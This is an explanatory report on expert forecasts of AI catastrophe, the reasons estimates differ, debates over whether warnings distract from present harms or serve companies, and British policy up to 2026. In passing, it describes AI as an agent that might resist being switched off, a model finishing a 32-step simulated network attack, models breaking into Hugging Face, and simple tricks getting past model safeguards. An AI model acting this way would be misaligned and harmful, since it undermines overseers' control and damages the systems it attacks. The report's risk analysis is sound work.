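The most detailed figures come from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries who had at least two years' experience of work on AI risk or three substantial publications about it. In the first round, in September 2025, each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm and 163 rated AI's lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. An expert who thought minor harm was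 most likely but much worse was possible might put 60 points on "minor", 30 on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". Two more rounds followed in October and November, and 214 experts took part in all three.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for five of the risks.

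| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking or weapon design, however the harm comes about | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, in which a race leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

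With pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks at 10% or more fell from 18 to five: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

The fall from 21.5% to 12% suggests that these experts expect fairly ordinary measures to remove almost half the danger from AI's capabilities. It doesn't show which measures would work, because Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario in one sentence and the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The estimated risk from power centralisation fell less. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

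The experts did not agree on which risks to worry about most. Each could pick three of the 24 risks, and only 27% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

### Adding up eighteen risks

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes would happen by 2030, and they warn against concluding that it is very likely because each has a risk of at least 10%. That chance depends on how much the risks overlap. If all 18 catastrophes were the same event under different names, and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would also be 10%. If they were independent, like 18 rolls of a ten-sided die, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%, leaving an 85% chance of at least one.

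The panel's averages raise the bottom of that range, since the total can't be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The top is probably too high, because the risks overlap. If terrorists used a model to make a pathogen, the deaths would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and also under competitive dynamics if the developer had rushed the model out to beat a rival. If the 18 risks fell into three independent groups, with complete overlap inside each group and a 10% chance of catastrophe for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 27%. With six such groups, it would be 47%. The study has no data to determine how many groups there are.

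A single hurricane can cost more than the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, killed about 100 people and caused about $125 billion of damage, by the US National Hurricane Center's estimate. Reaching the study's threshold of a million deaths would take about 10,000 such storms.

The loss need not come from a single disaster. At least one expert seems to have added up losses year by year, writing that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they tested the survey because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. If yearly losses can be added together, a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is fairly easy to believe and much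 less alarming than it sounds.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about far deadlier events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are dated. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for the period to 2100, covering all causes, including nuclear war and disease. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%.

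The two groups were further apart on AI. The median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. Because the tournament included so few AI experts, their median could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the tournament had defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity. The experts' estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

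| Median AI expert in LEAP | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: in 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow scenario is already hard to reconcile with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The rapid scenario also requires machines to match the best people at physical work, which is very different from proving theorems. The outcome will probably fall between the two, so the experts' answers imply a 2% to 10% chance of catastrophe this century.

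LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate of its probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were less worried than experts in 2022, but here they were more worried. The panel most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

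These answers help to test the Delphi figures. Both groups set the financial threshold at $100 billion, and LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower, so nearly any event that the Delphi panel would count as a catastrophe because of deaths or financial losses would also count for LEAP. LEAP's experts thought that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance of it happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. That puts the overall chance by 2031 at about 15%, or 25% if the 2031 estimate is not conditional on the event happening. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%, and gave at least 10% to each of 17 other risks.

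Differences in definition therefore explain only part of the gap between the Delphi study and the forecasting panels. The rest may be real pessimism. The Delphi experts may also have had in mind losses that build up over years, or harms without a price, such as the collapse of democracy, which are not "events" in LEAP's sense. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how quickly such losses could mount. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Cumulative losses would pass $100 billion within five years on either path, though only AI's share would count.

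### Surveys of researchers and personal estimates

In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (Grace et al.). The survey asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a 5% chance, and 38% of respondents gave them at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but about half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

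The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. But between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, even though the date by which they gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved up from 2060 to 2047.

Individuals have published their own estimates, which people in the field call "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Grey and Segerie list some of them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.9%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says more than 95%. Yoshua Bengio says 20%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic says 10–25%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the chance is effectively zero.

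In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He added that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's, and that he later said the risk from today's models is low. Asked about the figure on the BBC, Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

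### Why the estimates differ

Some of these numbers describe different outcomes. Grey and Segerie list the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's probability of doom as 46%. He gave that number in a 2023 post as the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%.

The time limit matters as much. The tournament's experts put the chance that AI causes extinction within about 78 years at 3%, while Hubinger put the chance within ten years above 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, it would compound to about 54% by 2100. Hubinger's estimate doesn't imply that total, because most of the danger could come in the few years when AI first surpasses people. Many of the individual estimates on Grey and Segerie's list have no time limit.

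Comparing averages can also mislead, because Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If five experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is nearly 14%. In the 2023 survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9% for the same answers. Part of the gap between the Delphi study and the forecasting panels therefore comes from using different averages, but nobody can tell how much without comparing the individual answers.

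Small changes of wording also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 47% put it above 10%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and 51% put it above 10%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so the narrower question should have drawn lower answers. Wording affected the researchers' dates even more. They expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116.

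People who worry about AI are also more likely to become experts on its risks and to fill in a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a form that let experts nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than experts in general. The tournament's experts leaned the same way. About 42% of them had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that puts AI among the gravest dangers, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. At a February 2026 gathering of leaders in the field of existential risk, the median estimate among 59 people was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose its power by 2100.

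Specialists in other fields give different answers. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round study of European AI policy from 2024, in which 18% of respondents, about four of 22, expected extreme risks to society from AI within two decades. Several said they worried more about nearer harms, such as the concentration of power. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to respond to their larger survey and found that most had responded at similar rates, which is a good reason to give its results more weight.

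### Tools or agents

Experts may still disagree when the question, time limit and sample are the same. To find out why, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found that their beliefs clustered into two worldviews. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

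The first group knew less about research on AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, or knew only the name. Among those who were very familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

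The evidence for that explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so this knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in views. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. Field had his respondents read a short passage, usually an argument about the dangers of technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one would expect some effect if ignorance were the main cause. His sample was also small. About one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship that paid for the study.

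Long discussion does not settle the matter either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 forecasters sceptical of an AI catastrophe and 11 worried about one. The two groups were still far apart when it ended. Someone who thinks of AI as software will ask for evidence that software could cause a catastrophe, while someone who thinks of it as a new kind of agent will ask why it would stay under control. Both can look at the same test results without changing their minds.

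### Can anyone check these numbers?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, whereas weather forecasters can check their predictions against hundreds of outcomes a year. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to check it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A claim that AI will kill everyone by 2036 is falsifiable, because people could still be alive then, but a claim that the chance is 10% is much harder to refute.

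Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help someone decide between a forecaster who had put the chance of catastrophe in that decade at 10% and one who had put it at 0.4%. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.6%, so someone who initially found them equally believable should raise their confidence in the second only from 50% to about 53%.

People can check forecasts of AI's abilities much sooner. In September 2025, when some of the short-term questions in its tournament had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the forecasts. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and the experts had given 24.6%. Four results from one fast-moving field are too few to discredit either group, but both had clearly expected slower progress.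 So had the researchers of 2023. They gave only six of 39 tasks less than an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years, and one of the six was solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Three years later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

These errors make the superforecasters' 0.38% look too low, since LEAP's experts put the danger several times higher if progress is rapid. But they do not show that 10% is right, because a person can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be correct that people would keep control of it.

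Comparisons within one panel are more reliable than the estimates themselves. The same LEAP experts answered for slow and rapid progress, and the same Delphi experts answered with and without mitigations, so any bias toward pessimism or optimism probably affected both of a panel's answers similarly. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that experts think faster progress would increase the danger several times over and that sensible precautions would reduce it a good deal.

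These estimates are too uncertain for precise calculation. With today's population of 8.3 billion, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction comes to about 32 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3% to about 250 million. Either figure is large enough for a government to take the risk seriously, but the two would lead to different decisions about how much to spend.

Repeating a survey question would show whether opinion is changing, but only if the question stays the same. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword one of LEAP's early results after critics pointed out that it misreported what the panel had been asked to predict (see the discussion under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*). Surveys by different groups are even harder to compare. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of the researchers who responded said that slower progress would make them most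 optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Support for slowing down has probably risen, but the size of the rise is unknown because the questions and samples were different.

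## Do warnings of catastrophe distract from other problems or serve the companies?

Critics of the warnings dispute more than the probability of catastrophe. Thorstad attacks the logic behind the warnings, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that society will change as quickly as AI does. Other critics object to the political effects of talking about catastrophe. They say it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, that it helps the companies it seems to accuse, or that a small group with unusual values has defined the danger for everyone else. Any of these complaints could be justified even if the danger is real.

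### Attention to present harms

In 2023, after the Statement on AI Risk, critics argued strongly that warnings of catastrophe distract from other problems. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such critics point to software that repeats the prejudices in the data it learned from, and to police forces that use AI against vulnerable groups. A 2024 reply, *Big bang, low bar*, appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The principle gives a reason to pay some attention to an improbable catastrophe, but it doesn't determine how much attention a minister should divert from other work.

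The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sided with the critics in *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024). After hearing 41 expert witnesses, the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and wrote that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. It thought an existential catastrophe was almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten. It wanted the government to do more about hacking, disinformation and discrimination, and to do more to help British firms profit from AI. A civil rights group and a technology investor can therefore both complain of distraction while wanting opposite things from the government.

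The committee did not dismiss large disasters. It thought a catastrophe, such as one causing more than 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage, was possible but unlikely within three years, and it asked for compulsory safety tests of the riskiest models. Some of its evidence is now out of date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told members that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which they would seem to need to overcome human resistance. But in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

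Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a newer version of the objection, based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, frequent descriptions of AI as if it were human, and little discussion of politics or the power of large technology companies. They conclude that such speculation makes it harder to regulate present harms. Their review is good evidence of what those papers leave out, but they did not measure how regulators spent their time. They also searched for papers in September 2024, before AISI and METR published most of the test results that now support the warnings.

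*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the objection on the public. The researchers ran them in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

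The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. In the larger third experiment, people who had read such headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. If reading about extinction makes people care less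 about present harms, the effect is probably small.

Ratings are a weak test of a trade-off, however, because a participant can give every risk a nine out of ten, while a government has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments leave open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Testing that claim would require comparing the officials, grants and parliamentary time devoted to each kind of risk before and after 2023.

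The European Union's AI Act shows that legislators can address more than one kind of danger. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes it as a law that focuses on present harms, and critics of those harms influenced it. But the Act also places duties on developers of models that pose systemic risks. Some measures reduce both kinds of danger. For example, fixing weaknesses in a hospital's computer network makes it safer from today's criminals and from much more capable AI systems.

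### What the companies gain

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. Sceptics have seen the companies' warnings as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026), and competitors make the same accusation. In April 2026 Sam Altman, who had himself signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over its restricted release of Mythos Preview, Axios reported. But outside tests showed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic's warning could have been both good advertising and true.

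A more serious charge is that companies use fear to obtain rules that keep out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to dominate the body meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits George Stigler with formalising the theory and warns that legislators who rush to protect the public from a new technology may invite capture. Safety rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% at one with $50 million.

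The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of capture "real and growing". Capture could happen without anyone exaggerating a danger, because officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a few company experts. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, told the committee that governments must not create a protected "cartel" in response to "speculative claims of AI risk". The firm had its own reasons to oppose regulation, so its evidence deserves as much caution as the companies' warnings.

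OpenAI's record fits badly with the theory that companies warn of catastrophe to get strict rules, because we would expect such companies to lobby for those rules too. The company thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). Sources tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI gave another $100 million. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour a single national approach and lighter regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

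The group's money also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary in June. Donors who wanted safety laws to keep out rivals would have little reason to oppose a legislator who wrote one. OpenAI says it is independent of the super PAC, and many OpenAI employees disliked the campaign. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

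Anthropic's record fits the theory better. It calls for stricter regulation and supports the state laws in California and New York. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour more oversight, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic could gain if its rivals had to adopt precautions that it already takes. But California's law covers only the largest models, which spares the start-ups that the fixed costs of compliance would hurt most. Either sincere concern or a wish to impose its own standards on competitors would explain the company's lobbying.

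Warnings can also serve a company that wants no new rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American AI companies used rivalry with other countries to seek regulatory relief from the government in exchange for voluntary cooperation. It adds that Anthropic's leaders have presented AI development as a race to manage severe risks before adversaries can exploit them. By that argument, the more dangerous the technology is, the more important it is for a responsible company to build it first. This may be the most useful form of the warning for a developer, because it makes the danger a reason to speed up rather than stop.

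Industry may also influence which dangers people discuss. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that current priorities in AI safety reflect corporate initiatives and technical research, so policymakers overlook addiction and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. A company can warn about a future superintelligence without changing what it sells today, but it would have to redesign a chatbot to make it less addictive.

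### Jacob Coxon's resignation

People who lose money by speaking out are harder to dismiss as advertisers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In his announcement, carried in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

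Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before leaving and presumably received theirs. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which could gain from publicity about the power of AI. But he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, which would probably make those shares less valuable.

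His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he is right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. This suggests that the belief is common among the staff, though a company founded on concern about AI safety tends to attract people who already worry about it.

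Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than they do to the press. If so, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. Outsiders can't check this, so the claim depends on his word. He was more critical of the companies' reasons for continuing. He wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but believed it had to build the technology itself because nobody else would act responsibly.

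Some AI company leaders have acknowledged the pressure of competition. In July, Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement said that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, and that society might need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* ("AI will kill all humans").

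The objection that warnings serve the companies is a good reason to examine the rules that companies propose and to prefer evidence from people they don't pay. But it is little evidence about whether a catastrophe is possible, and many of the professors who signed the 2023 statement had no product to sell.

### Who decides what counts as the danger?

Coxon wrote that nobody should start the final stage of the race from "a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat service. Researchers who study existential risk face a similar complaint about who makes decisions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, who were then working at Oxford and Cambridge institutes in the field, argued that the field's most influential approach reflects the values of an unrepresentative minority. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanism holds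 that developing beyond the present human form is valuable. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermism holds that, for some choices, the effects on the distant future matter most.

These beliefs influenced the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect few people would agree with that classification.

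The beliefs also affect how much people should sacrifice to prevent a disaster. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion expected lives (10^16 × 10^-6), more than the number of people now alive. Someone who accepts that calculation could use it to justify extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp worry about such measures and want the public to have a say through deliberative methods, in which citizens discuss a question before they decide.

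The case for preventing an AI catastrophe does not depend on this philosophy. Even the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk implies tens of millions of expected deaths among people now alive. Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophes vital, and they mainly criticize how the field defines them and what it would do to prevent them.

The field has broadened since 2021. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues both drew on experts from many countries, though these experts were not a random sample of the public. Money remains concentrated. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, a total that includes donors who want stricter rules. The center, which campaigns for limits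 on money in politics, argues that spending on this scale drowns out everyone else.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one prominent text from each of three groups that want to define the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen represents "accelerationists", who want faster progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study present injustice.

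| Text | Expected future | Who should act | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | A misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity | Governments, together | A global "off switch" for development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Technology and growth solve every material problem | Entrepreneurs and markets | Freedom from regulation |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI entrenches existing inequality | The communities that it affects | Community-led research and the right not to build harmful systems |

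Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt their own remedy, which leaves little room for trying a policy, watching the results and adjusting it. The criticism fits MIRI and Andreessen better than DAIR, which says that people can reshape or refuse AI. The study also uses only one text to represent each movement, which is a small sample. MIRI's co-founder thinks doom is almost certain, but most AI researchers think it is unlikely and so have no reason to regard the future as fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave the question of how these ideas reach policymakers to future research.

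### African governments' priorities

None of the three texts comes from a government that has to choose between computing and electricity. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches and other statements from ten African countries and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies of 13 countries. It rates the emphasis on economic development as high in all 13 strategies, but attention to safety as high in only two, those of Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six. Where safety appears, it usually means disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs. The Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber" worries him more than AI.

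One explanation is that governments short of money for health and electricity reasonably put distant risks second. Iluobe and Selvan find this incomplete, because some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Disinformation also has identifiable victims and fits existing law, while officials find it harder to turn worries about the global concentration of power into policy.

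Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to pay more attention to long-term dangers, and they rated the documents using their own judgement. Some of the gap they find may come from differences in vocabulary. They write that African strategies largely neglect the concentration of power, yet they report that Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms as problems. A Kenyan official who worries about foreign companies controlling the country's data may have much in common with a Californian who worries about a few firms controlling superintelligence.

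A country with other priorities is still exposed to a catastrophe that starts elsewhere. A pathogen made with the help of AI could spread to Lagos whether or not Nigeria had a policy on biological weapons. It is reasonable to expect the countries where developers work to pay for most of the prevention, but that would not give other countries a say in how it is done. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Research that Iluobe and Selvan cite found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African conditions, partly because of the continent's many languages.

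## How have the British, American and Chinese governments responded?

The American, Chinese and British governments have much more influence over frontier AI than African governments do. Most of the companies that build it are American, the best models with public weights are Chinese, and Britain has what its AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. All three governments have changed their positions since 2023, sometimes because of new evidence about AI and sometimes because of a change of leader.

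### Britain from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, the week before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, his government published research on AI's risks. According to City AM's *No10*, officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it was misaligned, misused or badly controlled. Experts in the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, called this "highly unlikely". They thought that for AI to pose such a threat, it would have to outpace the measures against it and stop people from switching it off.

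The two judgements are compatible, because a danger with a 0.1% chance of happening is very unlikely but can't be ruled out. But there was good reason to find out more, because officials also admitted in the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* that the models' abilities might be greater than they had been able to assess and had appeared faster than they expected.

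Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to study powerful AI systems. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains that the ability to build such systems was growing faster than the ability to make them safe, and that the first step was to understand them. It warns that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and notes that chatbots had given biased advice and promoted radical views and that some experts feared a permanent loss of control. AISI is a research organisation inside a ministry, not a regulator, so it depends on companies to let it test their models.

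By May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had just over 30 staff in London and planned an office in San Francisco, near the AI companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Its first published results covered five models. None could finish long, complex tasks without human supervision, and simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five.

Labour won the general election that July. Its manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but 18 months later it had not introduced a bill, as a contributor complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Ministers talked more about growth. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute and told the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected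 "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists would study weapons, cyberattacks and AI's potential to undermine human control, but would not decide what counted as bias or look into freedom of speech.

Despite Kyle's tone, the new list kept the catastrophic risks from 2023 and dropped biased advice. This gives limited support to the objection that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. One public body did stop covering a present harm, but other British regulators deal with discrimination, and Kyle justified the change by saying the public would expect a security body to leave such questions to politicians.

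### Why Andy Burnham changed his emphasis

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 with a largely domestic programme. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) cites the *Financial Times*' view that AI then seemed "largely peripheral" to him. It also cites the journalist Tom Ough's view that it took a cyberattack and a letter from AISI to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

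That account does not cover the events of the autumn. In September, Burnham faced questions in Parliament after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's warning, and after the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Burnham had already given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. At his party's conference, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

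Narayan was still reluctant to put demands on companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee asked in a letter whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Narayan said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

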